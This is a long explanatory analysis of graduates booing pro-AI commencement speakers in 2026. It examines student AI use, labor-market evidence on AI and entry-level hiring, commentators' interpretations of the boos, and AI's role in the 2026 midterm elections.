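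There is solid evidence that students use AI, but the evidence that they cheat with it is mostly anecdotal. Using AI in coursework can mean asking a chatbot to explain a lecture, and some courses required students to use it. Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University in Canada, told Rogelberg he was convinced that many of his students had used AI to cheat on a final exam. Eight percent got a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions, while many struggled with the essays or wrote about material he had never taught. He said he had seen nothing like it in 20 years. These results are good reason to suspect cheating in his class, but they don't show how many American graduates cheated. Theo Baker, a Stanford senior, wrote that cheating had become "omnipresent" at his own university.

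How often young people use AI explains some of the apparent contradiction. Gallup found that AI made 59 percent of those who never used it angry, but only 18 percent of daily users. Combining those figures with the size of each group gives a rough breakdown. Of every 100 young people, about 31 were angry, of whom around 11 never used AI, 4 used it every day, and 16 were in between. The angry people and the daily users were therefore mostly different people, so a crowd with thousands of regular users could boo AI even if few of those users joined in.

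Gallup treats this pattern as a sign that familiarity makes people more favorable to AI, but it could just as well mean that people who dislike AI avoid it. The report also concludes that negative sentiment was rising "even among frequent users", which its figures don't quite support. Daily users' anger and anxiety had barely changed since 2025, while their excitement had fallen by 18 points and their hope by 11. Kareen Gill, the American University graduate, described a similar loss of enthusiasm to NPR. She said AI was at first "this cool thing" that could write an essay for you, "but now like, we don't want that anymore".

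Still, many people both use AI and resent it. Maitraye Das told Rogelberg about students who felt they had to keep using it. They also saw professionals and teachers using it and asked why they should be "held to a different standard". Das calls this cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people often relieve by finding a justification.

It may be rational to use AI while objecting to it. Suppose everyone in a class knows they would all learn more if nobody used AI. A student who gives it up alone will spend all weekend on an essay that others finish in an hour, and may get a lower grade. Each student is better off using AI whatever the others do, so they all use it and all learn less. A student in that position can sensibly want a rule that stops everyone, including themselves. Similarly, drivers can reasonably complain about traffic while continuing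 to drive.

Employers add to the pressure on students to use AI. Christina Eid, a business student at American University, runs a yearly survey of students at its business school. The share who said potential employers had asked about their ability to use AI at work rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). Interviewers asked Eid about it every time in her own recent job search. Students who refuse to use AI could therefore miss out on jobs, even though using it could get them into trouble at college. In the Lumina-Gallup survey, 42 percent of students said their college discouraged using AI in coursework except in a few circumstances.

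Many students use AI because it is convenient and they think it works, not just because they feel they have to. In the Harvard Institute of Politics poll, 63 percent of college students had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to help with assignments at school or work. In Gallup's poll, 56 percent of Gen Z agreed that it helped people finish work faster, down 10 points in a year. Pressure from the job market doesn't explain why a student would have a chatbot write an essay after going to a party instead of working on it. Shelley, however, said he didn't really blame students, partly because falling financial aid had pushed some into part-time jobs that left them too little time to study.

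The charge of hypocrisy has some force against a graduate who let AI write essays and then objected to a studio letting it edit videos. Both save time and money by skipping work that a person could have done. But the graduate's essay didn't put anybody out of work, and the graduate can still be right that the studio's decision will. Most of the graduates who spoke to reporters objected to employers using AI in place of people, or to colleges punishing students for using it and then inviting someone to praise it. They weren't demanding that everyone stop using AI.

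## The job market facing the class of 2026 and AI's part in it

Many of the graduates who booed were worried about finding work, which had become harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree at about 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The rate had been 3.6 percent in March 2019, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a story on the New York State news site FingerLakes1.com.

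Recent graduates also had higher unemployment than workers overall, which was once unusual. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts June unemployment at 5.7 percent for recent graduates and 4.1 percent for all workers. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, traced this reversal to early 2019 and found that the gap had since become the widest on record. The reversal began before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it, though AI could have made it worse.

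Hollingsworth and Gecker reported in May that unemployment in this age group had reached its highest level in a dozen years. They didn't name a source, and the New York Fed's series doesn't support the claim. Georgetown CEW, a research center on education and work, gives the rate for March 2025 as 5.8 percent, slightly higher than a year later. NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* described the 2025 rate as the highest since 2021, so the rate was higher still during the pandemic. The reporters may have meant to leave out the pandemic years, but the 2025 rate would still be higher than the 2026 rate.

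After the ceremonies, unemployment fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. But underemployment rose from 41.5 percent in the first quarter to 42.5 percent in the third.

### What the two rates measure

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, so it leaves out graduates who are studying full-time or have stopped looking. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates in jobs that don't normally require a degree, such as shop assistant. The New York Fed identifies these jobs using a Labor Department survey about the education that different occupations need.

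The two rates are shares of different groups, so they can't be added together. The table applies them to 100 graduates who are working or looking for work.

| Of 100 graduates working or looking for work | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 6 | 5 |
| In a job that doesn't normally require a degree | 39 | 40 |
| In a job that does | 55 | 55 |

Fewer graduates were unemployed by the autumn, but about the same number had jobs that used their degrees. The drop in unemployment was a real improvement for graduates who had been living on savings, but it was less encouraging for those working outside their field, such as trained animators waiting tables.

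The New York Fed cautions that underemployed graduates' jobs are not necessarily unskilled or badly paid, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on. The underemployment rate was also higher as recently as 2017, according to *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies pay and working conditions. A large share of young graduates worked in such jobs long before AI could have been a cause.

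Senator Josh Hawley said that 30 to 40 percent of graduates were unemployed, which is five to seven times the actual rate. He may have been thinking of the underemployed, who make up about 39 of the 100 in the example, but they have jobs.

### The Cengage survey

Another possible source for a number like Hawley's is the Cengage survey that News 6 cited in its story on Caulfield's speech. The station reported that 30 percent of 2025 graduates had found full-time jobs, compared with 41 percent in 2024, but it left out that Cengage Group (2025) counted only full-time jobs related to the graduate's degree. Another 26 percent of the 2025 graduates were working in unrelated fields, so at least 56 percent had some kind of job. The survey found that 33 percent were unemployed and looking for work.

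Even 33 percent is far above the New York Fed's rate, and the timing probably explains much of the difference. According to CC Daily's *Heading for a career readiness crisis?*, Cengage ran the survey in the summer of 2025, when that year's graduates had been out of college for a few months at most. The New York Fed's group includes 26- and 27-year-olds who have had years to find a job.

The apparent fall from 41 to 30 percent is harder to interpret because Cengage's announcement doesn't make clear whether the class of 2024 answered in 2024 or in 2025. If they answered in 2025, they had a year longer to look for work, and the gap might not show a decline.

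Cengage's *2025 Graduate Employability Report* surveyed 971 recent graduates. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points, but neither the report's summary nor the announcement explains how Cengage found the graduates. The company also sells job training, so it has an interest in showing that graduates lack skills employers want.

Cengage Group's *How the Class of 2025 Is Navigating Entry-Level Work* (2026) followed up with some of the same people a year later. It reports that 45 percent of those who had been employed since the original survey had received a promotion, a new title or more responsibility, but not how many others had since found work. The original survey is reasonable evidence that many graduates spend their first summer without a job in their field, but it doesn't cover the class of 2026, who were still in college when Cengage ran it.

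### Comparing young workers in different occupations

None of these figures shows why jobs were scarce. To test whether AI contributed, economists compare occupations by their AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Software developers' jobs, for example, are highly exposed, while home health aides' jobs are not. If AI is reducing hiring, employment should weaken more in the exposed occupations, starting after AI tools became available.

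The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of those firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, and track the number of workers of each age in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

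Suppose that in November 2022 there were 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and another 100 in the three least exposed. By June 2026 the most exposed groups would have had about 89 and the least exposed about 110. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is how far the exposed groups fell short of the 110 workers they would have had if they had kept pace. Nearly half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five young workers was fired.

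The economists made the same comparison for older workers and found no similar gap. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general slump in an occupation should affect people of every age. If companies had lost interest in building software, for example, experienced developers should have suffered too. The argument isn't conclusive, since Brynjolfsson himself told NPR that companies tend to cut junior roles first in any contraction.

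The study's estimate of the decline has grown with each update, but part of the increase comes from a change in method. The first version, in August 2025, put the decline at 13 percent. A later one, with data to September 2025, put it at 16 percent, and the August 2026 version puts it at 19 percent. The two earlier figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for what was happening at each firm, while the latest is a simple comparison of headcounts. By that simpler method, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in about a year.

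Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Base pay did not follow the same pattern. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In jobs where people mainly use it to help them with tasks, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson's explanation is that language models learn from written material, so they are good at what new graduates learned from books, while older workers know things that nobody has written down.

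The economists call these findings descriptive. They acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The firms in those records are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap remains, however, when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

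Critics of the Stanford result often cite the Yale Budget Lab's 2025 study, in which Martha Gimbel and colleagues looked for disruption across the workforce and found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same study in support of their own first finding, that AI had not caused visible job losses across the economy. In their data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

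Both results can be true because beginners are a small part of any workforce. If workers aged 22 to 25 held 5 of every 100 jobs exposed to AI, a 19 percent shortfall among them would remove about one job in 100. An economist studying all workers could easily miss a loss that small, even though graduates applying for those jobs would notice it.

### What happened to graduates in exposed majors

Payroll records for a field leave out people who were never hired in it. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, avoids this problem by following graduates by major. It rates each major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered before ChatGPT.

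They then divided majors into ten groups by exposure. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering were among the most exposed, and nursing and education among the least. *Graduating into Disruption* found that graduates in the most exposed majors were five percentage points less likely to have a job initially than such graduates were before ChatGPT, and that their initial earnings were 13 percent lower. The economists compare this loss of earnings to the loss from graduating into a large recession.

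*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) attributes about half of that loss to lower pay within the industries these graduates normally enter, and the rest to graduates moving into worse-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The effects faded with time after graduation but were still substantial for the most exposed majors.

The paper's weak point is the timing of the decline it found. The most exposed majors began to fall behind "immediately following the introduction of ChatGPT", in the economists' words, but few employers can have reorganized their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its release, when it often got basic facts wrong. Technology companies were also ending a hiring boom at about that time. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that the paper strengthens the case for AI's role but leaves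 the technology slump as part of the explanation. That seems right, since the most exposed group includes computer science and engineering.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. This could have hurt young people in office jobs at almost the same time that ChatGPT appeared. But the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

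The end of the technology boom is a better-supported explanation. In 2025 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said that graduate unemployment was "primarily a function of a structural shift in hiring in the tech sector", as the supply of workers grew strongly, NewsNation reports. Technology companies had hired heavily after the pandemic and then stopped. This would have hit computer science graduates hard regardless of what AI could do. It explains less about other graduates, because the Stanford economists still found a gap when they excluded technology firms.

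More graduates were also competing for the same jobs. *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025) lists a growing graduate glut as one cause of the weakness, alongside AI and companies' preference for smaller staffs. A glut can explain why a larger share of graduates can't find suitable work, but it doesn't explain the payroll figures well, because more applicants give a company no reason to hire fewer people.

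David Deming, an economist at Harvard, thinks remote work is a better explanation than AI. New employees are harder to train when they work from home, and a company that hires remotely can choose experienced people from all over the country. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, reports that researchers at the New York Fed attributed 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Their study covered graduates under 29, whose unemployment rate averaged 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 and 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage point increase.

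The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because jobs that can be done from home are usually done on a computer, where AI is most useful. The gap that the Stanford economists found remained after they adjusted for remote work, while the New York Fed found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment. The two studies measured different outcomes, and young people's employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising their unemployment if they find work elsewhere.

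The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has a simpler explanation. It found that hiring was depressed across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and argued that this pointed away from AI. When companies neither hire nor fire, people looking for their first job struggle to find one even though workers aren't being laid off. The latest national figures still fit this pattern. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs overall. Low hiring explains why so many graduates struggled to find work, but it doesn't explain why young people in occupations exposed to AI did worse than those in other occupations.

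The best evidence against AI as the original cause is that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Deming told NPR that junior hiring started to fall about six months before it. A study by two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, described in The Economist, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI also began falling before the release, and fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. Google sells AI and so has an interest in that finding, but a study by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues also found that exposed workers' prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT.

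In partial answer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 occupations exposed to AI had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and that they fell below it later. Something other than AI may therefore have started the decline, and AI may have helped prolong it.

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised another objection. He told NPR that if AI were replacing entry-level workers, companies that use a lot of AI should be hiring fewer of them. He cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial technology company, and the research firm Revelio Labs. Among the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it.

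That is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of AI replacing workers, but growing companies tend to buy more of everything, including AI. They might have hired even more beginners without it. They may also have taken customers from competitors that then cut staff, in which case AI could lower employment in an industry while the companies that use it most expand.

### The evidence from the summer of 2026

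Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years, "even without a recession". In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August to check what happened. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education.

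Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, because so many graduates start looking for work at once. Summer figures should therefore be compared with those from earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in 2026, and graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

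This is the most direct evidence about the class of 2026, and it is partly reassuring because Fink's forecast did not come true that summer. But the study compares 2026 with the previous four summers, three of which came after ChatGPT's release, so its baseline would include any harm AI had done by 2025. The sample also includes people who graduated a few years earlier, and a monthly survey reaches so few recent graduates that it could miss a modest rise.

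Fairlie and Wu's result is also compatible with the losses found by the Census economists. An accounting graduate who takes a restaurant job isn't unemployed, so AI could make that graduate's first year much worse without changing the unemployment rate. The loss would show up in pay and underemployment. Underemployment rose one point between the first and third quarters of 2026, though a change that small could have many causes.

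Most of the other recent research suggests that AI has had a moderate effect on beginners in exposed fields. The August update of the Stanford study found a wider gap than before, and the Census paper followed in early September. Later that month, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a similar view. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) found evidence that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it could do more efficiently than people.

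The case for AI as a cause of graduates' difficulties was therefore stronger in late 2026 than when the graduates booed, but the case for it as the main cause remained weak, because the trouble began too early and affected too many fields. Larry Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, said that the labor market as a whole was not in recession, but that "it's clearly feeling like a recession for young college" graduates, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*.

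Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about AI's current effect on jobs, but all three signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace workers on a large scale. Caulfield's forecast was similar but left out the risk to jobs.

### Film, animation, media and music

There is much less evidence about the fields of the graduates who booed most loudly. Journalism is the closest match, since it is among the most exposed majors in the Census paper and Caulfield's audience included journalism graduates. But the losses of five points in employment and 13 percent in earnings are averages for a whole group of majors. Computer science and engineering have far more graduates than journalism, so they probably account for most of the result, and journalism graduates may have done better or worse than the average.

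Many communication graduates go into marketing. NPR lists marketing managers, along with software developers, among the AI-exposed occupations where young workers lost ground in the Stanford study. This finding supports the worry of someone like Sami Wargo, who had minored in advertising, more directly than it supports an animator's.

In official statistics, the information sector includes film, broadcasting, publishing and music recording, as well as software and telecommunications. EPI reports that the sector had recently lost jobs but employed only 2.3 percent of young graduates, so its losses are unlikely to explain the troubles of graduates in general. Those losses matter more to the media graduates in Florida and Tennessee, many of whom had trained for that sector.

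Several features of the data make an effect on artists hard to see. The main Stanford comparison uses ratings of exposure to language models, so it may understate the risk that image and music generators pose to illustrators and session musicians. The study's ADP records cover only full-time employees, while much creative work is freelance. A freelance video editor who drops from five clients to two has lost most of their income but still counts as employed in the unemployment figures.

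These industries had other problems too. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, which held up productions in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Anyone comparing film jobs before and after that release would have to separate the effects of the strikes from those of AI.

Ethan Lubin's complaint at UCF that companies were using AI to replace artists is therefore plausible but unproven as a general claim. The research partly supports Scott Borchetta's advice to make AI work for you, because employment held up better where people used AI as an aid. But the gains went especially to experienced workers, not to beginners like the graduates he was addressing.

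### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Companies often give AI as a reason for cutting staff or hiring fewer people. Cloudflare did so in 2026, and Schmidt later told a similar story about a friend's company. In Cengage's survey, 76 percent of employers said they were hiring the same number of entry-level workers as before or fewer. As reasons, 51 percent cited a tight labor market and 46 percent cited AI. The 76 percent includes employers whose hiring hadn't changed, so it doesn't measure how many entry-level applicants missed out on jobs because of AI.

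Employers may also find it convenient to attribute job cuts to AI, since investors are likely to be more impressed by a company that says it is using AI well than by one that admits it hired too many people or lost customers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and has an interest in defending them, has called AI a scapegoat. In remarks quoted by Fairlie and Wu, he argued that until December 2025 it was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has likewise said that he expected AI to have displaced more people by now than it has.

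Andreessen's argument leaves out one way that AI can reduce hiring before it is able to do the work. A manager who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may decide not to hire an analyst this year. A graduate then misses out on that job even if the manager turns out to be wrong about the technology.

Establishing that AI caused a layoff requires estimating how many people the company would have employed without it. Suppose a studio dismisses ten editors and announces that AI will do their work. If it had just lost a large contract and would have dismissed eight anyway, AI caused only two of the dismissals. Another studio might plan to hire ten graduates but find that six can do the work with AI. It has no layoffs to announce, but it hires four fewer people because of AI.

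A count of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would include ten at the first studio and none at the second. The payroll evidence suggests that young people more often lose out as they did at the second studio, since most of the gap came from reduced hiring. The four graduates that studio didn't hire couldn't know that AI was the reason.

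## Whether the boos marked a turning point: the commentary and the months after

Commentators were arguing about what the boos meant before graduation season ended. Some saw them as the start of a popular revolt against AI. Others blamed executives for not knowing how to talk to graduates, graduates for refusing to accept what was coming, or speakers and journalists for continually frightening graduates. May 2026 would be a turning point only if the boos were the start of a revolt, so that claim needs the most testing.

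### Earlier boos as political forecasts

Gizmodo's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Fails to Read Room on AI* made the boldest version of the claim soon after Schmidt's speech. It argued that spontaneous heckling of commencement speakers, as opposed to planned protest, is a "crude barometer" of the populist trends that will shape the next decade of politics. New York University students also booed the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt that month, but some of them had objected to his selection beforehand, according to Mind Matters (2026).

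That distinction is sensible, because an organized protest mostly shows what its organizers already thought. But Gizmodo treated the booing of Schmidt as unplanned, when student groups had campaigned against him for more than two weeks and had asked people to boo. The boos for Caulfield and Borchetta are better examples of an unplanned reaction.

Gizmodo offered two precedents. In December 2001 the newspaper publisher Janis Besler Heaphy asked graduates at Cal State Sacramento how far Americans would compromise their civil liberties for security, and the crowd booed her off the stage. In May 2016 Maria Elena Salinas, an anchor on the Spanish-language network Univision, defended the news media at Cal State Fullerton and mentioned Donald Trump. The crowd rumbled, then jeered when she switched briefly to Spanish. The public supported security measures for years after the Sacramento speech, and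 Trump won the presidency six months after the Fullerton speech.

Choosing examples in hindsight can make commencement boos look like an accurate barometer of public opinion. In May 2003, graduates of Rockford College in Illinois booed the New York Times reporter Chris Hedges for attacking the invasion of Iraq, and he cut his speech short. Someone relying on those boos would have predicted a decade of support for the war, but by 2006 most Americans thought the invasion had been a mistake. Other boos have not foreshadowed any political change, as when graduates in Philadelphia booed a reader in 2024 for badly mispronouncing their names.

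A fair test would mean listing every unplanned outburst over, say, 25 years, recording what each one seemed to predict, and counting how often the prediction came true. It would also mean counting the political shifts that no graduation crowd anticipated. Without those numbers, two correct predictions could easily be luck.

Even the two chosen crowds revealed little that people couldn't already see. Congress had passed the Patriot Act by large majorities two months before Heaphy spoke, and Trump had won most of the Republican primaries before Salinas spoke. Orange County, which includes Fullerton, voted for Hillary Clinton that November, so the jeers at Salinas were a poor guide even to the surrounding area.

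Gizmodo also cited a March 2026 poll in which AI had a net approval rating of minus 20, about the same as Trump's immigration policies. The poll is better evidence of AI's unpopularity than the boos, and it was available two months earlier.

### The case for a revolt

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thought the graduates were speaking for the wider public. Surveys broadly support her, since young adults were about as worried about AI as everyone else. But if the graduates were typical, the boos made a mood that much of the country already shared more noticeable and did not start it.

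The journalist Alissa Quart made a fuller case in June in Mother Jones' *College Grads Are Rejecting AI En Masse* (2026). She noted that technology executives had spoken at graduations for decades and that audiences had usually liked them, most famously Steve Jobs at Stanford in 2005. The executives represented a rich, growing industry that hired many young graduates, so listeners could imagine joining them, but many graduates in 2026 could not. Quart concluded that the booing "signals a sea change in public opinion".

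Quart's point about who could imagine joining the industry fits the applause for Jensen Huang at Carnegie Mellon. But it also implies that the booing depended on the audience, which counts against calling it a mass rejection. Quart also attributed the generation's joblessness to AI, a stronger claim than the labor research supports.

An opinion piece in the Hechinger Report argued that students were right to turn against technology billionaires themselves. It quoted Marc Andreessen lamenting the end of a "deal" under which the press revered company founders and universities gave them honorary degrees. Graduates at UCF shared that resentment, but graduates elsewhere still cheered Steve Wozniak.

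Quart called many young people "AI refuseniks", a poor description of a generation in which about half use AI every week. Krause (2026) argued in *Three Thoughts on Booing AI at Commencements* that students had not suddenly come to hate AI and that their feelings about it were "complex and contradictory". Krause, who teaches college writing, found freshmen more positive about AI than juniors, seniors and master's students. He suggested that freshmen in a required writing course might see AI as a good shortcut.

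One teacher's impressions are limited evidence, but they raise a possibility missing from the talk of a revolt. If students sour on AI as they approach the job market, each graduating class could be more hostile to it than that year's freshmen. Crowds might then boo every spring even if public opinion stayed the same.

### Whether better speeches would have helped

The public relations executive Parry Headrick blamed the trouble on executives' poor communication. In a mock guide based on the same idea, Semafor (2026) told speakers to keep any advice about AI to themselves and to avoid "triggering" terms such as chips, robots and gas turbines.

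In a Chicago Tribune column, Philomena Mantella, the president of Grand Valley State, wrote that the graduates were rejecting a "posture" that treated their uncertainty as ignorance and their future as something happening to them. She said they had nothing against technology. She argued that employers should value judgment and the ability to build trust, and cited New York Fed figures showing lower unemployment among recent philosophy graduates than among recent computer science graduates.

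Those figures don't show that employers were rewarding judgment, because a philosophy graduate who waits tables counts as employed. Mantella also has an interest in the argument, because she runs a university that sells a broad education.

Still, wording made some difference, and Borchetta's "Deal with it" probably made the booing worse. But Caulfield and Schmidt were more tactful, and the boos returned when they went back to praising AI.

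*Of Course They Booed*, by the education writer Audrey Watters, describes students who had done what adults asked of them, only to hear on graduation day that AI would destroy the careers they had prepared for. A kinder speech might have spared Borchetta some embarrassment, but it would have contained the same news and wouldn't have given a music production graduate a job.

Kevin Brown, the president of Asbury University in Kentucky, thought colleges shared the blame. In *The changing narrative of higher education in an AI era*, Brown (2026) wrote that they had spent years selling degrees as a financial investment that produced specialized, productive workers. He found the booing understandable ("Who wouldn't boo?") because AI is good at that kind of work, and praising it at a graduation tells people that what they have just bought may be losing value.

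This explains why a graduation was a bad place for the message, and it fits Kian Howe's complaint at Marquette that AI diminished the value of a degree. Brown wanted colleges to put more weight on wisdom, character and citizenship. Like Mantella, he was recommending the kind of education his own institution offers. Graduates of a college that took his advice would still have loans to repay, and they would probably be no happier to hear that employers needed fewer of them.

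### Defenses of the speakers

Some commentators thought the graduates were hurting their own job prospects. The marketing consultant Mark Schaefer worried about this in *AI hostility threatens job prospects for new graduates in AI-driven economy*, writing that "virtually every new job requires an AI-forward candidate". He overstated how many employers ask for AI skills, but the number was rising quickly, and a graduate who refuses to learn the tools may lose a job to one who has learned them.

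*Graduates let feelings known about who controls the future* (2026), an editorial in the News Register, an Oregon newspaper, quoted Julia Pilch, a student at Seattle University, who wrote, "Students don't want to adapt to AI because we shouldn't have to." She said students shouldn't have to choose careers based on what AI can't do, or train AI to do their jobs.

Pilch and Schaefer were partly answering different questions. He was predicting what employers would want, and she was objecting to them getting it. Someone could agree with both, and learn the software for an interview while supporting laws that limit how companies use it.

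Pilch's column in the Seattle Spectator (2026) also described "AI fatigue" among students who already had AI study tools, AI graders and AI that would do their assignments. These students had been adapting to AI for years. Booing a speaker for a few seconds didn't mean a graduate would refuse to use AI at work, and most of the graduates who explained themselves to reporters never said they would.

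In *Shame on the College Delinquents Who Mock AI Commencement Speakers*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, called booing disrespectful to the speaker and to fellow students who wanted to listen. He is right about the other students. Dillon Delaney at UCF disliked Caulfield's speech but didn't boo, and thousands of relatives in Arizona had come for an occasion they would not get again. Steidler weakened his case by adding, without evidence, that the hecklers probably lacked the character "to get a real job".

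Graduates at a ceremony can't ask questions, and if they leave early they miss receiving their degrees, so booing is one of the few ways they can respond. Stanford's protesters walked out instead. They made noise as they left, but afterward everyone else could hear Pichai.

Steidler could have made a better argument from the speakers' forecasts, because AI did keep advancing quickly. In November, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. Caulfield and Schmidt had told graduates to expect rapid change, which people planning careers needed to know and which was more useful to them than flattery, though less popular. This argument supports the speakers' forecast, but not their confidence that things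 would turn out well for the graduates.

### Whether speakers and the press fed the anxiety

Rikki Schlott, a New York Post columnist, thought graduates had heard too much about AI. In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, Schlott (2026) argued that nobody knows where the technology is going, that students probably understand it better than the typical speaker, and that all the talk was making Gen Z more anxious and spoiling the end of college.

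Her doubts about forecasting are well founded, since labor economists disagree so much about what AI has already done. But "scaring" is an odd word for these speeches. Caulfield promised economic growth and Schmidt told graduates that the future was theirs to shape, so the crowds in Florida and Arizona were booing attempts to cheer them up. Gallup had also found plenty of anxiety about AI among Gen Z before any of the speeches.

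Schlott's case is stronger against the press. In May the Associated Press overstated how unusual unemployment among graduates was, and clips of angry crowds made a few bad ceremonies look like a national event.

She also traced the trend of AI speeches to Caulfield's viral moment, which can't be right because Wozniak had made his joke a week earlier and Marquette had chosen an AI executive in February. The clip more likely discouraged later speakers from discussing AI. Schlott's list of classes that heard about AI includes two art schools, the Pratt Institute and the Kansas City Art Institute, whose students had as much reason as Caulfield's audience to resent praise of AI. Neither is a well-known case of booing, although their speakers may have criticized AI.

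### What was already happening before May

The boos would count as a turning point only if opinion or behavior changed direction, or changed faster, after May 2026. A great deal was already under way by then, so the change would also have to be hard to explain by those earlier developments.

Opponents of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, were winning local arguments well before the ceremonies. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) reported that critics had "the upper hand at the ballot box" and that only 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby. Republican senator Josh Hawley was among those worried about electricity prices, and some observers already expected a populist fight over the issue in 2026.

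Schneier made a similar prediction in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, before the first boos. He described the 2025 argument over AI as a "humanist" one about dignity and people losing work to machines, which is close to what Caulfield's critics said the following spring. The donors to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors who want light regulation, also evidently expected a political fight before the booing began. The fund and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

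Some protests took place at about the same time as the boos but had separate causes. WYSU (2026) reported that people demonstrated at the Utah state capitol on May 23 against a planned data center.

### AI in the midterm campaigns

Alex Bores, who favored AI safety rules, lost a Democratic primary in New York on June 23, in an early electoral test of the issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) still judged that such candidates were "far from silenced". It also suggested that the industry's own spending had made AI more visible to voters, which is another possible explanation for the attention AI received that summer.

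By the autumn, AI was a common subject of campaign advertising. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' ad spending, just ahead of crime. In almost half of the most competitive House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in the messages it posts online for allied groups to use. On the Republican side, a fund backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers.

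In November Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. Whether AI had much to do with that depends partly on the poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the findings of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the NBC exit poll figure. The two October results come from Hashim and colleagues.

| Poll | What it asked | Share citing AI or data centers |
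|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding your vote | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to your vote | 56% said a crucial or major factor |

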